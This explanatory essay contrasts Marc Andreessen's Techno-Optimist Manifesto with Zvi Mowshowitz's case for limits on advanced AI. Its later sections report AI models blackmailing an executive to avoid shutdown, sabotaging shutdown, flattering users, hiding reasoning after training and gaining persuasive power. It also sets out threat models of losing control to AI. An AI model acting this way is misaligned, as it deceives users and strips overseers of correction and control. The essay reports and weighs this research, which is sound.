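# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

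## The manifesto and the writer who answered it

On 16 October 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long essay in praise of technology, free markets and economic growth. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), answered it that autumn. Mowshowitz also wants faster growth and agreed with much of the essay, but he and Andreessen disagree about AI. Andreessen wants companies to develop it as fast as they can, and he treats talk of "existential risk" as part of a campaign against technology. Mowshowitz thinks that AI more capable than people could kill everyone, and that someone can favour technology in general and still want limits on AI. This account of his views draws on his essay "The Dial of Progress" and his weekly AI posts, not on a single point-by-point rebuttal.

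An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster that permanently ends humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Besides AI, the usual examples are nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer by studying crashes, but humanity would have no second chance to apply the lessons of an existential disaster. The worry about AI is that systems better than people at most tasks, including planning, could pursue goals their makers did not intend.

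AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. It includes policy, such as rules on what a company must test before it releases a model, and engineering. Mowshowitz discusses an engineering example in a later podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer who sees a bad plan in that reasoning may want to train it away. Mowshowitz argues that developers should never do this. The model may improve for a while, but the training can teach it to hide its reasoning while the reward for the bad behaviour stays in place.

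### Marc Andreessen and his firm

Andreessen helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, at the University of Illinois in 1993, then co-founded Netscape, which sold one of the first commercial browsers. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z. He often announces his views in essays with slogans for titles, including "Why Software Is Eating the World" in 2011, "It's Time to Build" in 2020, and "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. In the last, he likened people who want to regulate AI because of existential risk to a cult. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, presents the manifesto, published that October, as a sequel to that essay.

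Andreessen's writing has some influence in Washington as well as in California. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that he had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and that he often says aloud what other investors only think.

He also has money at stake. His venture capital firm, a16z, profits when the young companies it invests in rise in value, and its holdings include AI companies. In March 2023, for example, it led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI. Rules that slowed AI development could make such holdings worth less. This is a reason to read Andreessen's case with care, though it has no bearing on whether the case is sound. In its standard notice under the essay, the firm attributes the views in its posts to individual staff and not to a16z. Still, on 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist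 Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, an October 2023 podcast episode in which the two founders discuss the essay.

### What the manifesto argues

The essay appeared on a16z's website and, on the same day, on Andreessen's own Substack. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) gave its length as 5,221 words. It has 15 titled parts, starting with "Lies" and "Truth" and ending with a list of "Patron Saints". Many of its paragraphs are one sentence long, and more than a hundred sentences begin with "We believe". It has no footnotes. Andreessen offers the 56 names on the final list in place of citations and tells the reader to read their work. Much of the text is therefore assertion, but a chain of argument runs through it.

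Andreessen begins by arguing that everything good depends on growth, and that a society that stops growing turns to fighting over what it already has. He considers three possible sources of lasting growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking, and natural resources have physical and political limits, so he concludes that technology is "the only perpetual source of growth". He measures its progress by productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and materials. He argues that as productivity rises, prices fall and wages go up.

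He backs this with examples of inventions that dealt with problems: the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness, and vaccines for pandemics. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those it creates. The examples are good, but people lived with each problem for a long time before solving it, so they are weaker evidence about a problem that would leave no time to find a solution.

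Andreessen then turns to markets, which he thinks direct technology better than any government could. His main reason is Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem. Information about what people want, and what it costs to supply it, is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and no central office can collect it. In a market, entrepreneurs can see from a high price that something is scarce. They start supplying it for profit, and their competition brings the price down. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society.

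Andreessen answers the fear that machines will take people's jobs with David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. According to the theory, even someone who is the best in the world at everything gains by buying most things from others, because time spent on one task is time taken from a more valuable one. Andreessen concludes that free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology. The theory doesn't support that conclusion, because it explains why both sides gain from trade but doesn't set a minimum for wages. If a machine can do a job for less than it costs a person to live, the job won't pay a person enough to live on, even though the theory still holds.

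Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he borrows from the British philosopher Nick Land. Cheaper goods leave people with money to spend, their spending creates demand for new goods, and entrepreneurs invent things to meet it. He adds the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which holds that advances in technology speed up further advances. He then argues that because this process feeds on itself, people should push it along. He calls this accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

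Andreessen says the process most needs intelligence and energy. He wants to raise everyone in the world to the energy use of rich countries, then increase energy use a thousandfold, first in rich countries and then everywhere else. Nuclear fission could supply this without carbon emissions, and he expects fusion to follow. He recalls that in 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear power plants by 2000, which the United States never built. More energy and more intelligence would each help to produce more of the other. If both became almost free, he argues, physical goods would become as cheap as pencils, and the planet could support 50 billion people or more. *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (2023), Fortune's same-day report, highlighted that figure. More people would then have more ideas. Andreessen thus ends by treating population growth as a result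 of technology, after ruling out population as a lasting source of growth near the beginning.

Andreessen presents AI as a new supply of intelligence. He calls it a "universal problem solver" and says that it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that slowing AI down causes deaths, which he calls a form of murder. The thirteenth part, "The Enemy", lists existential risk as one of the names that the campaign against technology has gone by.

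Andreessen writes that an "intelligence takeoff" is close and that it will raise human abilities to heights nobody has imagined. Many people who worry about AI expect something similar, but he differs from them over who will be in charge afterwards. He writes that all the machines work for us and that people will always be the masters of technology, but he gives no argument for either claim. Nobody would ask for one about trains or electric lights, which have no plans of their own. He gives a partial answer in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), a conversation in which he presents AI as best understood as code. But code can pick actions in pursuit of a goal, as a chess program does, so calling AI code does not settle whether people will stay in control of it.

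The remaining parts are more about character than economics. Andreessen denies being a utopian and says he takes people as they are. He praises ambition, courage and strength, and he rewrites a passage from the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's Futurist manifesto of 1909, replacing "poetry" with "technology". He also lists Marinetti, who later helped write the Fascist Manifesto, as one of the patron saints, which critics emphasized. Axios, which read most of the essay as a statement of faith in technology and dislike of regulation, complained instead that Andreessen went too far near the end.

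### The debt to effective accelerationism

Meyer called the essay an effective-accelerationist manifesto. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. Anonymous Twitter accounts spread the idea in 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. Supporters of e/acc reply that technology companies already do more good than charities, because their products reach everyone who can use them, and that governments should leave the companies alone. Some also argue from physics that living things and economies both capture energy and use it to grow, and that a more intelligent civilisation captures more, so acceleration is in keeping with how nature works.

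The manifesto never uses the phrase "effective accelerationism", but it clearly draws on the movement. Its list of patron saints includes two of the movement's anonymous writers, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. @BasedBeffJezos, a former Google engineer, had helped to start the movement. Land is on the list too, although his views conflict with the essay's promise of machines that serve people. In his writing, the merging of technology and capital is a process that nobody steers and that leaves humans behind. Andreessen keeps Land's term, the techno-capital machine, but rejects his prediction and writes that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is".

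### Zvi Mowshowitz and his newsletter

Before writing about AI, Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and later worked as a trader. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he built a readership with weekly posts on the state of the disease. He publishes his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, on Substack and WordPress. He also copies posts to LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about the dangers of advanced AI since long before chatbots were common.

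Mowshowitz also writes at length about subjects other than AI. The day after the manifesto came out, he posted *Fertility Roundup #2* on LessWrong, and a week after that *Book Review: Going Infinite*, about Michael Lewis's book on the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The review's estimated reading time on LessWrong was 97 minutes.

The core of the newsletter is a numbered weekly post on AI. Mowshowitz covers the week's news under recurring headings, quoting other people at length and arguing with them. The early headings cover what people are getting out of AI models and where the models fall short. Jobs and regulation come later, followed near the end by a heading on people who worry that AI will kill everyone. Mowshowitz is also a keen user of the technology. In early November 2023 he was telling readers not to save money by using anything weaker than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model,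 for text that people would read.

Mowshowitz's stake in the subject is much smaller than a16z's. In *AI #45*, from around the new year of 2024, he invites readers to buy paid subscriptions and to donate to Balsa, a small nonprofit he founded to push for American policy changes that would help the economy grow.

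## What Mowshowitz accepts: growth, markets and energy

Balsa's first target was the Jones Act, a 1920 law that allows only ships built in the United States to carry goods between American ports. American shipyards charge several times as much as foreign ones, so little cargo moves between these ports by sea. Balsa wants Congress to repeal the law. It also works to make housing easier to build and environmental reviews quicker. Much of this would suit Andreessen, whose list of enemies includes bureaucracy and "vetocracy", a system in which so many people can block a project that little gets built.

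Mowshowitz gave the manifesto only a few paragraphs in his weekly post of late October 2023. He referred anyone who wanted a formal response to one by the political writer Matthew Yglesias. He agreed with Yglesias that technology is hugely positive in general, and that the people who deliberately held it back did serious harm that society should undo. He also agreed that there are important exceptions, including AI.

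Mowshowitz had already given up on answering such essays point by point. In *AI #15*, his weekly post from early June 2023, he mentions writing detailed replies to some arguments he thought terrible, apparently including those in Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World". He deleted the replies after deciding that they missed the point. The essay he wrote instead, a week later, discusses growth more than his October post does.

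Other supporters of growth liked the manifesto more than Mowshowitz did. The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed it with a couple of disagreements, and in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* he welcomed its enthusiasm as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s.

### Growth and what it costs

In the June essay, Mowshowitz imagines a single dial that controls the speed of progress in every field. He writes that he would "crank that sucker as high as it can go". Some setting would be too high even for him, but he doesn't expect anyone to offer it. If each technology had its own dial, he would turn most of them up and a few down. He wants more solar panels and more houses where people want to live. His candidates for slowing down include chemical weapons and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

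Mowshowitz is franker than Andreessen about the downsides of growth. Andreessen opens the manifesto with a list of claims about technology that he calls lies, including that it takes jobs, increases inequality and threatens health. Mowshowitz treats several of these as real effects of faster growth. He accepts that accidents happen, that some people lose their jobs even if the total number of jobs rises, and that inequality may get worse. He thinks growth is worth it anyway, partly because the harm from restriction is so hard to see. For example, people don't miss a medicine that no company developed. His position is easier to defend than Andreessen's because it doesn't deny that some people lose their jobs to machines.

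Both men also think stagnation leads to conflict within a society. Mowshowitz adds that people in a prosperous society have time to think, find it easier to speak up when something seems wrong, and will make sacrifices for a future they look forward to. He expects such a society to make better decisions about AI, so he sees growth outside AI as partly a safety measure.

### Markets and jobs

During the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike, Meta paid actors $150 an hour to record facial expressions and speech as AI training data, and promised not to reproduce any actor's face or voice. Mowshowitz mocked a magazine article that presented this as exploitation, pointing out that Meta was paying more than the market rate. He called himself a "short-term jobs optimist" partly because of work like this, though he expected that optimism to end suddenly at some point.

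Andreessen and Mowshowitz agree about the next few years, but Andreessen sees no such end point. He argues that people's wants are infinite, so demand is infinite, and job growth can continue forever. The first step is plausible, but endless demand for goods creates endless demand for workers only if companies need people to make those goods.

They differ in a similar way over regulation. Mowshowitz agrees with its opponents that rules easily backfire, but thinks AI will need some. He also distrusts plans that promise everything at once. In October 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera argued in Time magazine that the world could have progress, safety and democracy together. Mowshowitz liked their proposals but replied that everything is a trade-off, and that getting some of each would mean giving something up. Andreessen tends to deny trade-offs. For example, he says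 that profits and a welfare system do not conflict, because markets create the wealth that pays for welfare. Markets do create that wealth, but voters still have to decide how much of it to tax.

### Energy, abundance and population

Mowshowitz says people worried about AI should argue for faster progress in energy, housing, transport, immigration, health care and science. He thus shares Andreessen's wish for more energy and cheaper goods, though he sets no target like the manifesto's thousandfold increase in energy.

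Meeting that target on Earth would overheat the planet, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever the source. If eight billion people each used a thousand times as much energy as an American does today, they would release more than half as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The planet would warm by tens of degrees even without carbon emissions. People could use that much energy only by using most of it away from Earth, and Andreessen does expect them to settle other planets. His nearer goal, to bring poor countries up to the energy use of rich ones, doesn't face this problem.

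Mowshowitz shares Andreessen's worry about falling birth rates and has written a series of posts on the subject. Andreessen expects abundance to reverse the trend, but so far birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer. Mowshowitz looks for more specific causes, such as the cost of housing and the growing expectation that parents supervise their children at all times. If he is right, cheaper goods won't be enough to raise birth rates, because parents also lack time.

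### Nuclear power and the Precautionary Principle

Nuclear power is Andreessen's best example of harm done by caution. The Precautionary Principle, in its strict form, is the rule that society should hold back a new technology until someone shows it is safe. Andreessen writes that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, and he calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He adds that the rule would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire, and he expects its supporters to try to outlaw fusion too.

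Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution, even counting the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, six months before the manifesto came out. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, found that coal plants had replaced much of the electricity lost in earlier closures, and that most of the cost to society came from deaths due to the extra pollution.

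However, Andreessen is wrong about where the precautionary principle came from. West German officials developed it in the early 1970s as a general principle of environmental policy, with air pollution as a main concern. In the 1980s the government relied on it to make coal-fired power stations cut the emissions that cause acid rain. Governments then wrote it into international agreements, first on North Sea pollution and later in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The Rio version is much weaker than the one Andreessen attacks. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

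German law has an older link between precaution and nuclear power, but it doesn't help his case much. West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959, whose purpose was to promote nuclear power, made precautions against damage a condition for licensing a reactor. In a 1978 case about a reactor at Kalkar, the country's constitutional court held that citizens must put up with the small risk that remains after reasonable precautions.

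The American timing doesn't fit either. Orders for new reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the principle had any international standing, and the United States never adopted it as a general rule. Utilities eventually cancelled nearly half of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast, and high interest rates made long projects expensive.

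Regulation did play a part. Safety rules kept changing, so companies had to redesign plants they were already building. Regulators also assumed that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and told operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Critics object that this standard has no natural stopping point, because if a plant becomes cheaper to run, its owner can afford more protection and regulators can ask for it. Andreessen could have based his complaint about excessive caution on this history alone.

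Mowshowitz didn't discuss nuclear reactors in his October paragraphs on the manifesto, but his general view of energy restrictions puts him on Andreessen's side on nuclear power. So does Balsa's work on environmental reviews. A federal appeals court extended those reviews fully to nuclear licensing in 1971. Other people who worry about AI have defended nuclear power explicitly. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports AI safety work, commented on replies to the manifesto in November 2023 (reproduced on the archive page *Marc Andreessen*). Some critics had brought up thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960. Alexander answered that the backlash against thalidomide has hurt far more people than the drug did, "just like with nuclear power". Part of that backlash was a 1962 American law requiring companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it, which made new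 drugs slower and more expensive to develop.

A person can fear advanced AI and still think that regulators got nuclear power badly wrong. Nuclear power can be compared with coal because the harm from a reactor accident has a limit. Chernobyl, the worst so far, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within a few months, and the World Health Organization estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people could eventually die from the radiation. Engineers could also learn from the accident.

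### Who gains from an invention, and who pays

Andreessen bases another argument for leaving inventors alone on Nordhaus's estimate that they keep about 2% of the value they create. He concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

The estimate comes from Nordhaus's 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, and Andreessen reports it correctly. Nordhaus studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and put the figure at 2.2%. He used economy-wide data on productivity and profits, rather than the profits from individual inventions, to estimate how much of the gain from lower production costs companies had kept and how much had reached customers through lower prices. He found that innovators at first keep about 7% of the gain, and he judged that competitors then reduce this share by about 20% a year.

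A simplified calculation shows how these numbers lead to roughly 2%. Suppose an invention saves society the same amount every year forever, and let r be the rate at which people discount future money. The savings are then worth 1/r times the yearly amount. The innovator's part starts at 7% and shrinks by 20% a year, so it is worth 0.07/(r + 0.20). Dividing the second by the first gives the innovator's share:

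share = 0.07 × r / (r + 0.20)

With r at 9%, the share is 2.2%. It would be 3.3% if competitors caught up half as quickly, and would stay at 7% if they never caught up. The exact share depends on uncertain inputs, but in each of these cases most of the gain goes to other people. This helps Andreessen's case against slowing technology down, because the public would also bear most of the loss from a delay.

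The ratio leaves out harm to third parties, because Nordhaus measured how companies and customers divide the gains from higher productivity, and productivity figures mostly exclude harm to anyone else. An average over the whole economy also can't show whether a particular product is worth having. Leaded petrol, which went on sale in 1923, benefited drivers by making engines run better and made money for its manufacturers, but the lead harmed children's brains for decades.

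It also leaves out how incentives change when the possible harm is very large. A company might have $10 billion in assets and a product that would bring the world $100 billion in benefits, of which the company would keep $2 billion. If the product also has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $200 billion, so the world should expect to lose $100 billion overall. But the company can lose at most its $10 billion in assets, so its expected loss from a disaster is $100 million. It expects to come out $1.9 billion ahead and therefore has a reason to go on. The numbers are invented, and Mowshowitz doesn't make this argument about Nordhaus, but the problem is familiar from nuclear power. In 1957 Congress capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident, because companies were unwilling to build reactors if a single disaster could bankrupt them.

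The usual remedy is liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause. Mowshowitz called liability and mandatory audits "very good ideas" when commenting on an October 2023 poll about AI regulation. Liability works less well the further the possible damage exceeds a company's assets, and it can't work for human extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

### AI more capable than people

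Mowshowitz's support for technology extends to most AI. He calls the everyday benefits of AI models "mundane utility" and wants people to have more of them. When Bengio and Privitera proposed putting existing AI to wider use, he gave the idea "two thumbs up", with some worry about the goals people would use it for. He also welcomed their proposals to monitor the large amounts of computing power companies need to train the most advanced models, and to have testers look for dangerous behaviour. He thought the package was a good start, but not enough to deal with the danger from AI more capable than people. His disagreement with Andreessen is over building such AI.

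## His objection to naming existential risk an enemy

In the manifesto's section "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that society has endured a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life for six decades. He gives twelve names for the campaign, starting with "existential risk". The others include "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", internet companies' term for their work against fraud and abuse. He adds that many of the ideas behind the campaign come from Communism.

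The enemies Andreessen lists have little in common. Supporters of de-growth want rich countries to produce less, so he has reason to count them as opponents. But he also lists risk management, which his own firm practices when it spreads its money over many young companies, knowing that most will fail. Meyer also thought that risk management need not hinder ambitious technology.

Existential risk is an especially odd entry on the manifesto's list of enemies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term, sorted such risks into four kinds in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). One is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have had. The manifesto also names stagnation as an enemy. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, two of Andreessen's patron saints, worried about technological catastrophe too. In 1955 Russell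 and Albert Einstein signed a declaration warning that nuclear war could end the human race, and von Neumann published an essay titled "Can We Survive Technology?"

Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also criticizes the people who hold those ideas. He describes people "captured" by them as suffering from *ressentiment*, Friedrich Nietzsche's word for the bitterness that people who feel powerless turn into a morality. He also calls deceleration, his word for slowing technology down, a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering. Mowshowitz wants more children, more energy and fewer deaths, so the description doesn't fit him. Even if it did, his motives would not show whether AI is dangerous.

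Other admirers of technology disliked this part of the manifesto. The technology blog Techdirt, in its *New Year's Message* (2023), agreed that innovation lifts people out of poverty but objected that Andreessen treats anyone who asks who gets the resulting wealth and power as an enemy of progress.

Mowshowitz can be harsh about opponents too. In *AI #35: Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), the weekly post where he comments on the manifesto, he writes that some people who dismiss the danger from AI are fooling themselves and others are lying. He thinks it is sometimes right to yell at people whose mistake could get everyone killed, even if the mistake is honest. But he adds that his best friend doesn't believe in AI doom and that this is "completely fine".

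### From technology in general to AI

Mowshowitz objects to the reasoning that equates worry about AI with hostility to technology, rather than going through the list of enemies one by one. He writes that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", a common phrase on LessWrong meaning that an idea isn't right just because foolish people oppose it. The mistakes over nuclear power are therefore little evidence about AI.

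He then gives fentanyl as an example of a technology that people would be better off without, taking it from Yglesias's reply to the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Mowshowitz argues that even people who think drug bans do more harm than good would praise a chemist who discovered fentanyl and decided not to publish. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because hospitals use fentanyl for pain relief during surgery. Still, hardly anyone thinks that more fentanyl on the street would be progress.

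Mowshowitz also calls AI the manifesto's core subject. That overstates its place in the text, since Andreessen writes much more about markets and energy. But if some technologies are exceptions to the rule that technology is beneficial, Andreessen needs a separate argument that AI isn't one of them, and he mostly offers the good record of earlier inventions.

Mowshowitz had little patience with critics who disliked technology itself. Pirate Wires, Mike Solana's technology publication, summed up the press reaction to the manifesto as "This is literally fascist". Mowshowitz enjoyed Solana's mockery of the bad critiques but noted that he had left out the good ones.

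### Why Mowshowitz thinks AI could kill everyone

His argument starts from the view that human ability is not a natural limit for machines. In October 2023 he pointed to Eureka, a system from Nvidia and several universities in which GPT-4 wrote the reward functions used to train simulated robots. These are rules that score how well a robot is doing. GPT-4's rules beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, and they looked less like rules a person would write as the tasks got harder. Mowshowitz expected robots to go quickly from clumsy to childlike to athletic, and then well beyond any athlete.

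He also thinks that developers don't know how to give such a system the goals they intend. One common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. That October, researchers at Anthropic reported that models trained this way often gave users the answers they wanted to hear. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, most of the models repeated the mistake even though they could identify the right one. Mowshowitz argues that the method is working as designed, since people like agreement. Developers can correct for each error they know about, but he expects the corrections to need to be more and more precise as models become more capable.

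A machine that could persuade people to give it power would not need weapons. Mowshowitz notes that founders of religions and successful dictators have persuaded millions, so at least that level of skill is possible. An AI could reach it and then talk to everyone at once, testing which messages work. Training on human ratings (RLHF) also rewards persuasion, because persuasive answers get better ratings. He therefore expects AI to become superhuman at persuasion before it surpasses people at everything else. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed and wanted to bet against this prediction.

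Mowshowitz praised, with reservations, a paper in which the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that even obedient AI might leave people without control. If every company had an AI that did what it was told and made better decisions than the managers, a company whose managers insisted on approving each decision would be slower than its rivals. Managers would therefore have a reason to stop checking. Armies and governments face the same pressure. Eventually people may hand over most important decisions without anyone having chosen that result.

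Loss of control doesn't have to mean extinction, and Mowshowitz says little in his October post about how one would lead to the other. People who share his view usually argue that almost any ambitious goal takes land, energy and materials, which people also need to live. An AI that didn't care about people could kill them by using these things up, much as people have destroyed animals' habitats without hating the animals. It might also act against people because they could switch it off. This argument depends on the AI caring little or nothing about people. An AI with slightly wrong goals might leave them enough to live on.

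Mowshowitz doubts that ordinary testing would give enough warning. Google DeepMind had just published a proposal for evaluating AI by measuring harms such as discrimination and misinformation. He replied that developers can measure a harm statistically only if they can tolerate it happening a few times. They also need to be able to withdraw the model afterwards, which they can't do once they have released it for anyone to download.

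### Andreessen's answers

Andreessen made his fullest case against these fears in "Why AI Will Save the World", four months before the manifesto. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that living things evolved to fight for survival, but AI is mathematics and code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". In his view, it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

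Andreessen is right that nobody should assume a machine has an animal's instincts. But the argument Mowshowitz accepts doesn't depend on instincts or on AI being alive. A system trained to complete a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task afterwards. Owning an AI also doesn't guarantee control over it. In February 2023, four months before Andreessen's essay, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft, which owned the chatbot, had not wanted this and regained some control by limiting the length of conversations.

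In the June essay, Andreessen also calls the fear of extinction unscientific, asking what would test the hypothesis and how anyone would know the danger was near. These are good questions, and people worried about AI had few precise answers in 2023. Nobody can test the prediction of extinction itself, but researchers can test the steps leading to it, such as whether models resist being shut down.

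Much of the essay is about motives. Andreessen borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol, the Baptists because they thought alcohol was wrong and the bootleggers because they made money when legal sellers had to close. Andreessen casts worried researchers as the Baptists and the heads of big AI companies as the bootleggers, who want rules that would keep out smaller competitors. His warning about big companies is reasonable, though a16z also has a financial stake in the outcome, and the warning doesn't show that the worried researchers are wrong. Andreessen also discussed these views in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, from the same summer. The interviewer generally agreed with him but warned readers that they might not be satisfied by his attempts to press Andreessen on some arguments.

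Andreessen's remaining argument is that the greatest danger is China winning the race to build advanced AI and using it for authoritarian control, so the United States should build it as fast as possible. He returned to the subject of American leadership in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen. The danger of China winning is a serious reason for the United States not to slow down alone, but the argument depends on the winner being able to control what it has built, which Mowshowitz disputes.

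Andreessen's later defences have dealt more with attitudes and timing than with control. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, an interview soon after the manifesto, he pointed to people's faith in progress between about 1880 and 1940. Yet people in that period still regulated new machines. In 1926, for example, Congress required pilots to have licences and aircraft to pass inspections, and much of the aviation industry supported this.

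In a16z's podcast *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (April 2026), Andreessen argued that both utopians and doomers expect change too soon, because a world of 8 billion people is messy and slow to adapt. If he is right, people will have more time to notice problems. But the claim fits poorly with the manifesto's "intelligence takeoff". It also doesn't cover AI that acts for itself, which might not have to wait for people to adopt it.

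### The evidence since 2023

Both men expected AI to improve quickly, and it has. In March 2025 the research group METR estimated that the best model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, up from a few seconds in 2019. Newer models can complete much longer tasks. Companies now sell AI agents that pursue a goal over many steps, so Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster is weaker than it was in 2023.

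The evidence on control is more mixed. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The percentages therefore don't measure how often models will do this at work, but the test does show that a model can choose a harmful act to avoid being shut down without being asked to.

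Another experiment shows how easily such results can mislead. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even when told to allow it, and much more often without that instruction. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the models that shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. Conflicting instructions explain that result better than a drive to survive. Even so, a system that switches off only when the instructions are worded exactly right is not fully under control.

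Ordinary use of ChatGPT has given support to Mowshowitz's worry about RLHF. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company later said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. It withdrew the update within days, so Andreessen could reply that people stayed in charge. They did in this case, because the fault was easy to see and the model did not hide it.

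AI has also become more persuasive, as he predicted. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. The human debaters were ordinary volunteers, not history's great persuaders, so Mowshowitz's stronger prediction remains open.

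Andreessen's firm, a16z, has made at least one plainly false claim about control. It told a House of Lords inquiry into large language models that recent advances had "resolved" the problem that nobody can see the logic behind an AI model's conclusions. Researchers could not explain most of what happens inside a large model then and still can't.

Overall, the evidence has weakened Andreessen's premise that AI has no goals and stays under its owners' control, and strengthened several of Mowshowitz's. But none of these experiments shows that more capable AI would kill everyone.

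### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

The manifesto's harshest charge is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is a form of murder. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* took the charge to cover anything that impedes AI. Andreessen doesn't mention regulation in that passage, but "any deceleration" would include a rule that delayed a model by a month for safety tests.

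The charge of murder has a point, because if AI would have found a cure a year earlier, a year's delay kills patients, even though nobody can name them. But murder normally means killing someone on purpose. If failing to prevent a death were enough, an investor who funded a chatbot company instead of malaria nets would also be a murderer.

The charge also counts only the deaths on one side. An invented example shows how to count both. Suppose that a year's delay costs 10 million lives, and that AI might otherwise kill all 8 billion people. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by

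10 million / 8 billion = 0.00125, or 0.125 percentage points.

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would therefore support the delay if it removed more than one-eightieth of that risk. If causing 10 million deaths through delay is murder, as Andreessen's rule implies, then raising the risk of extinction by 0.125 percentage points for the sake of speed is also murder, because the expected number of deaths is the same.

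Ten million is a generous figure. Road crashes, one of Andreessen's examples, kill about 1.2 million people a year. If a delay led to only those deaths, the break-even point would be 0.015 percentage points. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI could have prevented all those deaths, the break-even point would rise to 0.75 points. Some uses of AI would also kill people. An army with better AI might lose fewer soldiers to friendly fire, another of his examples, and still kill more people in total.

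The calculation leaves out future generations. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, and those lives count as much as present ones, the break-even point falls to about 0.001 percentage points. Many people reject that way of counting because they think nobody is harmed by never being born. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people alive now, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Some delay can still be worthwhile, but only while it makes superintelligence safer fast enough to justify the deaths in the meantime.

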